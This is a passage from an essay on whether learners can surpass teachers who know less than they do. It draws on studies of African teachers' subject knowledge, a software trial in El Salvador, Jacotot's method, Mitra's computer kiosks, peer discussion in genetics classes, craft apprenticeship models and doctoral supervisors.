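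In both studies, pupils seemed to pick up their teachers' general beliefs about whether evolution has good evidence behind it or whether the world is warming. They mostly did not pick up their teachers' beliefs about details and mechanisms. Teachers may reveal their general attitude in every lesson, while a particular misconception may come up once or not at all. This is a guess from two small studies, but it would explain why their results look so inconsistent.

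Students who share a misconception with their teacher may not have learned it from the teacher. A review of research described by the National Academies found many of the same misconceptions about evolution among the general public, school pupils, science teachers and medical students. Most teachers probably acquired theirs as children, in the same way as their pupils, and kept them through years of education.

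### Teachers who have not mastered the curriculum

The teachers in Sadler's study knew more than four-fifths of the answers. In many poorer countries, teachers know much less of what they are supposed to teach. *The Lost Human Capital* (Bold, Filmer and colleagues, 2017) used surveys of primary schools in Kenya, Mozambique, Nigeria, Senegal, Tanzania, Togo and Uganda. Examiners tested fourth-grade pupils one at a time and read the instructions aloud in the child's own language. Teachers marked a mock pupil's test, which showed whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

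The researchers converted the results into years of the school curriculum. After about three and a half years at school, the average pupil had mastered 1.5 years of it. The average teacher had mastered 3.7 years in mathematics and 3.5 in language, and just over a third of teachers had mastered two years at most. This strict measure requires a teacher to get every question for a grade right. Allowing for a few slips raises the teachers' average to 4.5 years, still short of the primary curriculum they were meant to teach.

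To find out how much this matters, Bold and colleagues used a method that they credit to Metzler and Woessmann, who had applied it to sixth-grade pupils in Peru. Like Hanushek and colleagues, it compares each pupil's results in two subjects, but only where the same teacher taught both. The influences that the subjects share then include the teacher's energy as well as the pupil's ability and family. With α as the effect of the teacher's knowledge:

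mathematics score = α × teacher's mathematics + shared influences

language score = α × teacher's language + shared influences

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the shared influences:

difference in pupil's scores = α × difference in teacher's knowledge

This comparison is more convincing than the one between countries, because each pupil has the same teacher for both subjects and national traditions matter less. It would still be misleading if teachers put more effort into the subject they know best, because α would then include the effect of that effort.

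Bold and colleagues estimate that pupils score 0.09 standard deviations higher after a year with a teacher whose knowledge is one standard deviation higher. They cite a study in Pakistan that used a different method and found 0.07. About half of the benefit disappears by the following year. A pupil who had such teachers for four years would therefore be ahead by 0.09 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125), or about 0.17 standard deviations.

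This adds up because the teachers have a great deal to learn. Officially, primary teachers in these countries should have mastered at least the lower secondary curriculum. Bold and colleagues calculate that if all of them had, pupils would have gained an extra 0.67 to 0.84 of a year of learning after four years at school. That would close about a third of the gap between what pupils know and what the curriculum expects.

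A teacher's knowledge could be a strict ceiling only for pupils who had reached it, and few had. Fewer than a quarter of pupils had mastered three years of the curriculum, and about a third of teachers had mastered two at most. If teachers and pupils were matched at random, only about one pupil in 12 (0.25 × 0.33) would have mastered three years and have a teacher who had mastered no more than two. The real figure is probably lower, since Kenya had both the best pupils and the best mathematics teachers. Most pupils were well below their teacher's level, and knowledgeable teachers still helped them on average, presumably by explaining things better and marking work correctly.

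Knowledgeable teachers were also only one of several things that pupils lacked. Teachers in these schools were away from the classroom 44% of the time, which left pupils with less than three hours of teaching a day. Bold, Filmer and colleagues (2019) simulated what would happen if all new teachers met the official standard of education and schools taught for the official number of hours. In the simulation, learning almost doubled within 30 years.

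The evidence on teaching methods is less clear. Economists made the same comparison between reading and mathematics in 14 French-speaking African countries, using tests of teachers' subject knowledge and of their skill in teaching it. Subject knowledge had a large effect and accounted for 37% of the differences between countries in average achievement. The estimated effect of teaching skill was much smaller, but it was too imprecise to rule out a larger one. But *Participatory teaching improves learning outcomes* (Jakob, Büchel and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in Tanzania in which changing how teachers taught raised results.

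### Ways round the teacher

If gaps in a teacher's knowledge hold pupils back because the pupils have nobody else to learn from, another source should help. *The Relative Effectiveness of Teachers and Learning Software* (Büchel, Jakob and colleagues, 2021) tested this in Morazán, a poor rural district of El Salvador. The median primary school mathematics teacher there could answer only 44% of 50 questions taken from the curriculum for grades two to six.

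The researchers randomly divided 158 classes in grades three to six into four groups. The first group could attend two extra mathematics lessons a week with a certified teacher hired for the experiment. The second spent the same time on laptops using Khan Academy, a free learning program, supervised by an adult who was told not to help with the mathematics. The third used the same program with a hired teacher in the room, and the fourth had no extra lessons.

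After six months, the offer of extra lessons with a teacher had raised scores by 0.15 standard deviations. The program raised them by 0.21 with a supervisor and 0.24 with a teacher. Both differences between the program and the extra lessons without it could be due to chance (p = 0.24 and p = 0.10). The trial shows more clearly that pupils could learn at least as much from a program and an adult who explained nothing as from a certified teacher. Büchel and colleagues estimate that only a teacher better than 91% of those in the district would have matched the program. Two of the researchers were unpaid officers of the charity that ran the lessons, although the random assignment gives some protection against bias.

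The program's advantage appeared mainly in grades five and six, where gaps in the hired teachers' own knowledge would do the most harm. They could answer 75% of third-grade questions but only 54% of sixth-grade ones. But the program also let pupils work at their own pace and gave them immediate feedback. In classes of 27 pupils, extra lessons with a teacher had no effect, while the program still raised scores by 0.14 to 0.17. Class size doesn't change how much mathematics a teacher knows, so gaps in knowledge cannot fully explain the program's advantage.

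Software does not always beat a teacher. Büchel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in India in which pupils' results got worse when a program replaced their ordinary lessons. The teachers there were well trained, and the program did not adjust to each pupil. The program was a worse source than the teachers it replaced, so the result in El Salvador depends on how little the teachers there knew.

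Pupils in El Salvador may also have learned from each other. Classes that received no extra lessons, in schools where other classes did, finished 0.14 standard deviations ahead of classes in other schools. The researchers could not establish why, but they think pupils who used the program influenced their friends.

The knowledge in a learning program comes from a person who understood the mathematics, so a pupil who uses one in effect has a second teacher. A textbook can do the same for a pupil who reads well, and this may be how the stronger readers in Sadler's study got past their teachers' mistakes. Many of the pupils with the least knowledgeable teachers can't read well enough to use a textbook this way. In Mozambique and Nigeria, Bold and colleagues found that four out of five pupils could not read a simple word of Portuguese or English after more than three years of lessons in the language.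 Unless somebody at home can help, these pupils will learn little mathematics at school that their teacher does not know.

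## Classes in which nobody knows the answer

In 1818, Joseph Jacotot began teaching French literature at the University of Louvain, in what is now Belgium. He was a former artillery officer and mathematics teacher who had left France when the Bourbon kings returned to power. Many students who wanted to attend knew no French, and Jacotot knew no Dutch, so he could not explain anything to them.

The philosopher Jacques Rancière retells the story in *Le maître ignorant* (1987, translated as *The Ignorant Schoolmaster*). Jacotot found an edition of the French novel *Télémaque* with a Dutch translation. Through an interpreter, he told the students to learn the French text with the help of the translation. When they were halfway through the first of the novel's books, he told them to keep repeating what they had learned, and to read the rest only well enough to retell it. Then he asked them to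 write, in French, what they thought of the novel. He expected terrible mistakes, but according to Rancière's source they did as well as many French people would have.

Jacotot and his followers turned this into a method, which Suso López describes in *Télémaque, au coeur de la méthode Jacotot*. On the first day, the teacher read a paragraph aloud in the foreign language, and the student memorised it in both languages and wrote it out. Each day the student recited everything so far and added about half a page, finishing the first book in a month or two. The teacher asked questions that sent him back to the text, such as how to say a particular phrase. If he got one wrong, the teacher told him to check the book rather than correcting him. Grammar came last, when the student could look for examples of each rule in pages he knew by heart.

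### The evidence for Jacotot's method

Rancière takes the results of the first experiment from an article published 20 years later in the movement's own journal. The passage he quotes includes no marks, student numbers or comparison with an ordinary class. In *The Ignorant Schoolmaster*, a sympathetic account of Rancière's book, Citton (2010) adds "so we are told at least" when he reports the students' success.

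The students were adults who had chosen to come, and they could already read and write. They may also have had help from classmates who knew French, or from others in the region, where many educated people knew it. This makes it hard to say how much the method contributed, though the story is still plausible, since a determined adult can learn a good deal of a language from a text and a translation.

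Rancière concedes that the case is ambiguous, because Jacotot was a teacher of French. Jacotot therefore went on to teach painting and the piano, at which he was incompetent. He also taught law students to plead in Dutch, and Rancière reports that they pleaded very well. It is unclear who judged this, since Jacotot didn't know Dutch. If the students were native speakers, they already knew the language and only had to learn to plead.

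The method became famous anyway. In 1829, The Spectator wrote that Jacotot's ideas threatened to revolutionise teaching, if the witnesses could be believed. Schools using the method opened in places including Paris, London, Vienna and Barcelona, and most closed in the 1840s. The closures are not good evidence against the method, because Jacotot had died, his followers had fallen out, and some of them had used his name to sell books that had little to do with his ideas.

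The changes his followers had to make are more informative. Literary translations of *Télémaque* were too loose for students to work out the French from them, so the followers produced strictly literal ones. Jacotot's students could learn pronunciation by imitating a native speaker, but students learning English from a Frenchman could not, so some followers added tables that matched letters to sounds. A teacher could leave out whatever the book contained, but somebody had to supply what students could not get from it.

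### Checking effort without knowing the subject

Rancière separates two things that teachers usually do together. They direct the student's will by setting a task and insisting on attention, and they direct the student's intelligence by explaining. Jacotot did only the first, leaving his students to make sense of the book themselves. Rancière regards explanation as harmful because it teaches students that they can't understand without it. He also sees a regress. If a student needs a teacher's reasoning to understand the reasoning in a book, it is not obvious why the student wouldn't need further reasoning to understand the teacher's.

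This resembles the regress in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates questions a slave until the slave arrives at a geometrical truth. Rancière objects that Socrates knew the answer and led the slave to it. A teacher who doesn't know the answer can't do this, and has to ask real questions.

Such a teacher also has to find out whether the student is learning anything. Rancière admits that only someone who knows a subject can judge the results, so an ignorant teacher checks instead that the student has searched. In one of Jacotot's examples, a mother who can't read wants to teach her child to read. A neighbour writes out the Lord's Prayer, which the child knows by heart. The mother asks where "Father" is, sees whether the child points to the same word each time, then covers a word with her finger and asks what it is. In another example, a man who knows no Greek tests a schoolboy on Aesop by having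 him recite the fourth word of a fable, write it down and compare it with the book.

These tests would catch a child who was guessing or had not done the work, but they are much worse at catching consistent errors. A child who consistently mistakes the third word for "Father" will pass the mother's first test every time. The boy could copy his Greek perfectly without knowing what the fable is about. An ignorant teacher can check whether answers agree with each other and with the page, but this helps only to the extent that the page determines the right answer.

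Rancière's main argument against the need for explanation is that children learn their first language without it. That is true, and Simon is a striking example. But children hear or see their language for thousands of hours from people who respond to what they say, and a pupil with a chemistry book has nothing comparable.

Rancière might not be troubled by these objections, because he cares about what people can do once they assume that everyone is equally intelligent, not about teaching French more efficiently. Citton explains that Rancière treats equality as a starting point, not a finding. Rancière also doesn't want to abolish teachers, and Biesta (2017) too argues against reading him that way. As an empirical claim, though, "one can teach what one does not know" needs better evidence than Jacotot left.

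### Molecular biology in a village

Sugata Mitra, an Indian education researcher, used a computer in place of the book. In 1999 he put one in the wall between his office in New Delhi and a neighbouring slum, and let children use it without instruction. *Self organising systems for mass computer literacy* (Mitra, 2005) reports on similar computers at 23 places in rural India. He tested a group of children at each place over nine months, and concluded that groups of children can learn to use computers and the internet on their own, whoever they are and wherever they live.

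Using a computer is unusually easy to learn this way because every click has a visible result. Molecular biology is harder, since nothing happens on the screen when a child misunderstands DNA. Mitra chose it for *Limits to Self-Organising Systems of Learning* to find out where learning without a subject teacher would stop. In Kalikuppam, a remote village in southern India, Tamil-speaking children aged 10 to 14 had a public computer with material on the subject, most of it in English.

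The children knew almost nothing about molecular biology at the start. After about two and a half months with only the computer, they scored about 30% on a test, about the same as pupils who had been taught the subject at a nearby state school. Mitra then added a mediator, a young woman who knew no biology, to encourage the children and ask them what they had found out. After a similar period with her, they scored about 50%, as high as pupils with a qualified teacher at an expensive private school in New Delhi. ZDNet's *How semi-literate children in a remote Indian village taught themselves molecular biology* adds that they had picked up a few hundred words of English.

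It is impressive that these children learned any molecular biology, but the comparisons between the groups are much less convincing. The three groups were not randomly assigned, and they differed in language, wealth and time spent on the subject. The village children may have worked on it for five months because a visiting researcher had asked them to, while for the Delhi pupils it was one more topic. Equal averages on one test also do not show equal understanding, particularly when the average is only half marks.

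The mediator's contribution is also uncertain. The children's scores rose by 20 points while she was there, but they also had another two and a half months with the computer. To separate the effect of her help from that of the extra time, Mitra would have needed a second group that continued without a mediator.

Critics who visited other sites were less impressed. Mark Warschauer, an American researcher on technology in education, went to the original kiosk in New Delhi and found that the internet connection seldom worked and there was no special material in Hindi, the only language the children knew. The children spent nearly all their time on games and drawing programs. Payal Arora, who studies digital media, looked for two kiosks in the Indian Himalayas in the late 2000s and found that neither was still in use.

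Mitra's best answer to doubts about individual sites is that he tested children at 23 of them. An abandoned kiosk shows that nobody maintained it, but children could still have learned from it while it worked. But those tests measured computer skills, so they don't support the result in biology. They give even less support to what he said about the education system at a conference in California, according to The Independent: "It's just that we don't need it any more."

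The randomised trial in El Salvador is better evidence for a more modest version of his idea. Children there used a learning program beside an adult who explained nothing, but the program gave them exercises in a sensible order and showed them immediately whether they were right. The children in Kalikuppam had to work out for themselves how to study material that biologists had written for other readers, which may be why they reached only 30% before anyone helped them.

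### Genetics students who voted three times

Jacotot's students and the children in Kalikuppam could find the answers in a text, but students who discuss a question among themselves may have only each other. In many university courses, the lecturer asks a multiple-choice question, and the students vote electronically, discuss it with their neighbours and vote again. More of them are usually right the second time. Those who changed to the right answer may have come to understand it through the discussion, or they may have copied a neighbour who already knew it.

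Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Why peer discussion improves student performance on in-class concept questions*, separated these explanations in a genetics course with about 350 students at the University of Colorado Boulder. They wrote 16 pairs of questions. The two questions in a pair tested the same concept but described different situations, so students could not simply reuse their first answer. Students voted individually on the first question, discussed it and voted on it again. They then voted individually on the second question. The lecturer gave no answers until after all three votes.

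On average, 52% of students were right on the first vote, 68% after the discussion and 73% on the new question. Of those who switched from a wrong answer to the right one during the discussion, 77% also got the new question right. If they had only copied a neighbour's answer, most of them would probably have got the new question wrong.

Of the students who were wrong both before and after the discussion, 44% got the new question right, which is more than guessing would explain. Some of them had presumably heard an argument that made sense to them only when they tried to use it on the new question.

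Smith and colleagues also concluded that discussion helped in groups where nobody had the right answer at first. They had no record of who talked to whom, so they estimated this from the votes on the hardest questions, which few students had answered correctly before discussion. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of students are right on the first vote and the class splits into random groups of three. The chance that all three members of a group are wrong is 0.8³, or 51%. If groups could learn only from a member who already knew the answer, at most the other 49% of students would understand the new question. With four options, a quarter of the remaining 51% would guess correctly, so the highest possible score would be about 62%. If 70% of the class are then right, some students must have learned in groups where nobody knew the answer.

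This estimate depends on which students talk to each other. If they also listen to the row behind and the groups really have five members, only 33% of groups start with nobody who knows, and the highest possible score rises to 75%, so a result of 70% would prove nothing. The argument also requires the two questions to be equally difficult, and this design can't rule out that students improved by thinking alone for a few more minutes. I would therefore put more weight on the finding that students could use what they had learned on a new question than on the finding about groups where nobody knew.

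### Right answers and confident answers

To test whether discussion spreads whichever answer its supporters hold most confidently, psychologists followed 208 undergraduates in six courses through 86 questions. For each question, the students chose an answer alone, rated their confidence, talked to a partner and answered again. Students who started with the right answer were more likely to keep it than students who started with a wrong one. Their greater confidence explained only part of this difference. The rest was probably because it is easier to give coherent reasons for a right answer. Proposals to have AI models debate in front of a human judge depend on right answers being easier to defend in a similar way.

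Confidence is a poor guide when most people share the same mistake. The psychologist Asher Koriat showed this in 2012 by pairing the answers of people who had not talked to each other and taking the more confident answer from each pair. On questions that most people got right, this worked better than relying on the better member of the pair, but it did worse on questions that most people got wrong, because people were more confident in the popular answer whether or not it was true.

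A discussion about why summer is warm might go the same way. If three students all believe that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, nobody has a reason to object, and they may finish more certain than they began. If each has a different wrong answer, they at least have to explain themselves, and one of them may notice that his explanation doesn't work.

### How much help discovery needs

Teachers have argued for decades about discovery learning, in which pupils work out ideas from materials or problems before anyone explains them. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark argue in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* that it overloads beginners. People can hold only a few new things in mind at once, so a beginner searching for a solution has little capacity left to learn from the search. Experts manage better because they can draw on what they already know.

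*Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues, 2011) combined the results of 164 studies, the largest body of evidence on discovery learning. In 580 comparisons, pupils who had to discover things without help did 0.38 standard deviations worse than pupils who received explicit instruction. In another 360 comparisons, pupils who received help with discovery, such as feedback, worked examples and requests to explain their thinking, did 0.30 standard deviations better than pupils taught in other ways. Many of these comparisons come from the same studies, so the averages are less certain than the number of comparisons suggests, but the difference between the two results is large.

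People often cite only half of the paper's findings. Mathematical Musings' *Yes, actually* points out that supporters of explicit instruction cite the paper as evidence, although the paper's answer to the question in its own title is closer to yes. Both sides can find a number in it that supports them, because "discovery" covers everything from leaving a child alone with a box of magnets to a carefully planned lesson.

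By this standard, none of the successful classes relied on unassisted discovery. Jacotot's students had a reliable text and a teacher who made them point to the words that supported each answer. The genetics students had a lecturer who chose a question with a definite answer, and neighbours who expected reasons. The children in Kalikuppam came closest to unassisted discovery. They had accurate material, but nobody asked them to explain anything until the mediator arrived, and they made slow progress before then.

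Somebody outside each class also knew the answers. Fénelon, who wrote *Télémaque*, knew French, and the lecturer knew genetics. This matters even when the expert says nothing, because an expert can choose a problem students can solve and leave out ones that would only confuse them. A group working on a question nobody has answered cannot be sure that it can solve the question, and may not be able to tell whether it has finished.

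The expert can also explain the answer afterwards. When Smith and her colleagues later compared discussion alone, a lecturer's explanation alone and the two together, students learned most from the combination. Experiments on the order of teaching found similar results for older students, who tend to learn more if they attempt a problem before the teacher explains it. Pupils in the second to fifth grades, however, tend to do better if the explanation comes first.

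## Craft apprentices who learned from several masters

Jacotot's students could find most of what they needed in a book, but most of what an apprentice clockmaker needed in 1600 had never been written down. Much of a craftsman's knowledge is tacit, meaning he uses it but can't fully put it into words. As *Human major transitions from the perspective of distributed adaptations* points out, experts may not know how they do what they do, or remember the steps by which they learned it. But a master who can't explain his skill can still let an apprentice watch him work for several years.

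In 1989 the education researchers Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman described how apprenticeship works. The apprentice first watches the master do the task. He then tries it himself, while the master corrects him and helps with the parts that are still too hard. As he improves, the master helps less, until the apprentice can work alone. Collins and his colleagues wanted schools to teach reading, writing and mathematics this way. Teachers would have to think aloud, because pupils can't see the steps a teacher does mentally when solving an algebra problem.

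The anthropologist Jean Lave studied apprentice tailors in Liberia, whom she and Etienne Wenger describe in *Situated Learning* (1991). The apprentices learned the steps of making a garment in reverse, starting with buttons and hems, then sewing the pieces together, and finally cutting the cloth. A crooked button takes a minute to redo, but a bad cut wastes the cloth. By the time the apprentices cut any cloth, they had handled many finished garments and knew what each piece was for.

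European masters often taught less deliberately than this. *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr 2017) reports that apprentices seem to have started by making deliveries, cleaning and guarding the shop, and that masters trusted them with expensive materials only later. It cites one historian who says apprentices learned by "stealing with their eyes", and another who compares them to apprentice minaret builders in modern Yemen, who rarely ask questions and receive more reprimands than corrections. An apprentice who is reprimanded learns that something is wrong, but he has to work out what by watching people who do it right.

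European shipbuilding, clockmaking, lens grinding and printing all advanced between 1500 and 1700, mostly without help from formal science. De la Croix and colleagues attribute much of this progress to apprentices who learned from more than one master and could copy the best one. If every apprentice had copied only one master, and copied imperfectly, we would expect crafts to have slowly become worse.

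### The better of two masters

In their model, each master has a cost of production, and a lower cost means greater skill. Costs follow an exponential distribution, in which low costs are the most common and very high ones are rare. Suppose the average cost is 1. The chance that a given master's cost is above x is then e^(−x). If an apprentice learns from m masters chosen at random, the best of them has a cost above x only if all m do, and the chance of that is

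(e^(−x))^m = e^(−mx)

This is another exponential distribution, with an average of 1/m. An apprentice with two masters can therefore expect to learn a method that costs half as much as the average master's, and one with four masters can expect a method that costs a quarter as much.

The gains are this large because the exponential distribution makes masters very unequal. Nearly a tenth of them have costs below a tenth of the average. If costs were spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2, the best of m masters would have an average cost of 0.8 + 0.4/(m + 1), and learning from a second master would lower that cost by only 7%.

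| Masters per apprentice | Average cost of the best, exponential distribution | Average cost of the best, even spread from 0.8 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

De la Croix and colleagues also assume that nobody can tell how good a master is without working for him. They concede that this is implausible when masters differ so much, but answer that some of the differences may have been hidden, because a technique can have little use until other knowledge advances. For example, very precise metalworking became far more valuable once steam engines needed pistons that fitted tightly but moved easily.

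An apprentice who copies the better of two masters equals that master and surpasses the other. If every apprentice does this, the average craftsman improves from one generation to the next, but nobody improves on the best method already in use. In the model, this improvement can continue forever because the exponential distribution always includes somebody with a lower cost. In a town with 30 masters, it would stop once everyone used the best of the 30 methods.

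For a craft to go further, somebody has to have a new idea. In the model, each craftsman gets one after his training and uses it if it is better than what he learned. The researchers set the quality of new ideas very low, to match the slow growth of population before the year 1000. At that setting, fewer than one in 100 craftsmen with a single master improve on what he taught them. A craft can therefore advance even if nearly everyone in it only copies, as long as they can choose whom to copy and a few people try something new.

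### Uncles, guilds and journeymen

Learning from a stranger was risky because a master could use an apprentice as cheap labour and teach him nothing. The apprentice might not find out until years later. Fathers had less reason to cheat their own sons, so without some way to enforce a contract, craftsmen would learn only from their fathers.

An extended family or clan could punish an uncle who broke his word, so its boys could learn from several relatives. But those relatives had learned from the same people and knew mostly the same things. Guilds and courts could enforce contracts between strangers, which let apprentices learn from masters with different training. The table shows the model's results for each system, with training costs set so that apprentices have the same number of masters in clans and guilds.

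| Who enforces the training | Masters per apprentice | Productivity growth in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (family only) | 1.00 | 0.29% |
| Clan | 1.06 | 0.30% |
| Guild | 1.06 | 2.14% |
| Courts, with an open market | 1.08 | 2.87% |

An average of 1.06 masters per apprentice means that about six apprentices in 100 have a second master. These few are enough to make productivity grow seven times as fast under the guild as under the clan, but only because the second master knows things that the first does not.

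Historical records fit this picture fairly well. In seventeenth-century London, relatives trained only 7 to 28% of apprentices, while in China and India craftsmen usually learned within the family or clan. Many London apprentices left their first master early, and by one estimate 22% of those who left moved to another. In much of Europe, newly trained craftsmen, called journeymen, travelled from town to town before they became masters, much as researchers now move to another laboratory after a doctorate. A journeyman saw new methods in each workshop and could teach the apprentices there what his old master had taught him. Nuremberg's metalworkers and Venice's glassmakers made apprentices swear not to practise their trade elsewhere, evidently because they believed that travellers spread valuable techniques.

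Showing that this explains Europe's technological lead is much harder. By one set of estimates, productivity grew about 2.5 percentage points faster per generation in Western Europe than in China between 1000 and 1820. The model can reproduce the gap with only 1.07 to 1.15 masters per apprentice. But the researchers chose the cost of training to produce this match, and they had no direct count of how many masters real apprentices had. The calculation shows that a little mixing could have had a large effect if masters differed as much as they do in the model.

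Learning outside the family may have contributed more than the guilds themselves. Many guilds limited the number of apprentices to keep prices high. After 1600, technology advanced fastest in the Netherlands and Britain, where guilds were relatively weak. This fits the model, in which an open market does better than a guild.

### When nearly every copy is worse

The apprentices in this model copy perfectly, whereas Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, assumes that almost nobody does. In each generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. The most common result falls short of that person's skill by an amount a. Results vary around this with a spread of b and a long upper tail, so a few learners do much better than the rest. Because of this tail, the average learner falls short by a − 0.577b, slightly less than a.

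The best of N learners is on average b × ln N above the mean of the group, where ln is the natural logarithm. The next generation copies that person, and loses a − 0.577b in the process. The average skill of the group therefore changes in each generation by

−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

If a is 7 and b is 1, average skill grows when there are more than about 616 learners (ln N > 6.423). With 4,000 learners, the average rises by about 1.9 per generation, and with 100 it falls by about 1.8.

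Nearly every learner in this group ends up worse than the person he copies, and each has only about one chance in 1,100 of doing better. Even in a group of 616, nobody does better in 57% of generations. But when somebody does, everyone in the next generation copies the improvement, and in the long run these gains make up for the losses, so the craft survives.

The learners' mistakes have to differ from one another. If b falls to 0.5, so that learners make much the same mistakes, the group needs about 675,000 learners instead of 616 to keep its skill. In the terms used for Simon's parents, scattered errors help here because one occasionally turns out to be an improvement, while a consistent error only lowers everyone's skill. Variety matters similarly for AI models trained on the games of many weaker players.

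Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait in Australia had almost all of these and hundreds more. Bone tools had become rarer in Tasmania over thousands of years and then disappeared, although stone tools had improved slightly. Henrich estimates that the island had roughly 800 people who could learn a given skill from each other. By his formula, a group of that size can keep any skill for which a is less than about 7.3 times b, and will gradually lose harder ones. This would explain why stone tools improved while bone tools disappeared.

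### Doubts about Tasmania

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this explanation. They argue that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are surely harder. If so, they did not lose their most difficult skills first, although the model predicts that they would.

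They also doubt that people copied the most skilled person they could find. Many studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents, and in simulations where they learn only from a parent of the same sex, population size does not affect skill. Henrich had already extended his model so that some people copy the best person and the rest copy their parents, which slows any change but leaves the threshold where it was. This version assumes that people lose no skill on average when they copy their parents, which is generous given how much they lose when they copy anyone else. Some studies of real societies attribute 70 to 80% of craft learning to parents, while others find that parents explain as little as 5% of how adults differ in behaviour.

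The theory also predicts that among living or recent societies, larger populations should have more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested this while allowing for other influences, such as how risky the environment was. Only two of the eight found the expected relationship, one among 10 groups in Oceania and the other among 45 small food-producing societies. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, report the defence that these studies count the people in each society separately, although neighbouring societies learn from each other. This is reasonable, but then the studies can't support the theory either. The objection about bone points is more serious, and Tasmania now looks like a poor example of the process Henrich described.

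### Arrowheads, knots and paper aeroplanes

Experiments can control who learns from whom. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a study, published in 2013, for which Maxime Derex and colleagues recruited 366 male students. The students watched a demonstration of how to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, then made them over 15 rounds in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Larger groups were more likely to improve their tools, less likely to make them worse, and more likely to keep making both kinds.

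Andersson and Read reanalysed the data from this experiment in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and concluded that larger groups did worse. Since the two analyses disagree on the direction of the effect, the result probably depends on how researchers measure performance, which makes the experiment weaker evidence than it first appears.

*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture in animals, humans and machines* summarises two experiments by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues that are closer to apprenticeship. The researchers arranged participants in chains of "generations". In some chains, each learner could study the work of only one person from the previous generation, while in others, five learners could study the work of five people. In the first experiment, beginners had to reproduce a picture with image-editing software. Over ten generations, learners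 with five people to learn from kept improving, while those with one did not. The second experiment began with people trained to tie difficult knots. Both kinds of chain lost skill, but those in which learners had only one person to learn from lost it faster. By the last generation of each experiment, everyone with five people to learn from was better than everyone with one.

An experiment with paper aeroplanes had the opposite result. Participants learned from one, two or four earlier participants, and only those who learned from one made planes that flew further over the generations. But participants couldn't choose their teachers, and had to spend a minute and a half with each one, in random order, including those whose planes flew badly. Participants with more teachers had access to better planes but had trouble making use of them, perhaps because they spent so much of their time on worse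 ones. A real apprentice faces a similar problem, since he or she could lose a year finding out that a second master has nothing to teach.

Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments in which larger groups did better, and cite two that point the other way. They also point out that participants in most of these experiments could combine what they saw from several people, whereas each learner in Henrich's model copies one person.

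A learner can gain more by combining what several teachers do well than by copying the best one. Suppose one toolmaker makes good blades with weak handles and another makes poor blades with strong handles. An apprentice who copies the better toolmaker still makes a flawed knife. One who copies the first toolmaker's blade and the second's handle makes a better knife than either, without inventing anything. The experiments with several models can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the best model and how much came from combining several.

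Learning from several masters helps only if the masters differ, and successful copying makes them more alike. If every workshop adopts the best current method, an apprentice gains nothing by visiting a second one. Derex and Mesoudi describe models in which groups that meet too often invent less, because they no longer have different ideas to combine. A journeyman who came from a distant town every few years may therefore have been more useful than one who came from the next street every month.

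### Knowing which result is better

Having several teachers doesn't help a learner who can't tell which of them to copy. Suppose that an apprentice has two masters from the exponential distribution, and picks the better one with probability q. The better of two has an average cost of 0.5 and the worse an average cost of 1.5, so the apprentice can expect a cost of

0.5q + 1.5(1 − q) = 1.5 − q

If he always recognises the better master, his expected cost is 0.5. If he is right 80% of the time, it is 0.7. If he guesses, it is 1, the same as with a single master. If something misleads him into picking the better master only 40% of the time, it is 1.1, which is worse than if he had never met the second master. These figures are a little too pessimistic for an apprentice who makes honest mistakes, since those are most likely when the two masters are nearly equal and the choice hardly matters, but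 not for one who judges masters by their clothes.

In many crafts, people can judge the work by testing the product. They can see whether a barrel leaks, or check a clock against a sundial. Families also seem to have had some idea of which masters were good. In eighteenth-century Augsburg, apprentices whose parents couldn't afford the usual fee ended up with masters who did inferior work. But some faults take longer to appear. An apprentice mason can see straight away which of two masters builds faster, but by the time the faster master's walls begin to crack, the apprentice may have been building the same way for 20 years.

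## Scientists who outdid their doctoral supervisors

Doctoral students learn research much as apprentices learn a craft, by doing it for several years under somebody more experienced. But a thesis has to contain something new, so every successful student ends up knowing more than the supervisor about at least one question. Surpassing the supervisor as a scientist is harder, but three students of the Italian anatomist Giuseppe Levi arguably did. Salvador Luria, Renato Dulbecco and Rita Levi-Montalcini each won a Nobel Prize, and Levi never did.

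Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Exaptation*, compared the citations of students and their supervisors in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. For each student and supervisor, they drew a network of the pair's papers, linking two papers whenever a later paper cited both, and treated tightly linked clusters as research topics. Only 3 to 6% of students had more impact than their supervisor on the supervisor's main topics, but about 40% did on the supervisor's secondary topics.

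The definitions exaggerate this contrast. A supervisor's main topics are the ones on which he published most, so an equally good student who divided her time differently would tend to fall behind him on them. The comparison also disadvantages students in general, because supervisors have already been successful enough to attract students. Even so, it seems fairly common for a student to surpass a supervisor in part of the supervisor's field.

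### Standards and the choice of problems

For *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed 41 of the 56 Nobel laureates then living in the United States. Many had worked early in their careers under scientists who also won the prize. They most valued gaining a sense of which problems were important, and considered the facts and techniques they learned there secondary. One said that his supervisor had taught him to look for important things instead of working on endless detail. Another had learned that an unimportant experiment could be just as difficult as an important one.

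A supervisor can recognise an important question without being able to answer it. Students who learn this judgement can use it on problems the supervisor never solved or never worked on. High standards also help, because they make a student discard mediocre results that a journal would have accepted.

But Zuckerman interviewed only people who had succeeded. Other students of the same supervisors may have learned the same standards and chosen equally ambitious problems without success. To find out whether the supervisor made a difference, researchers need to compare all the students of some supervisors with all the students of others.

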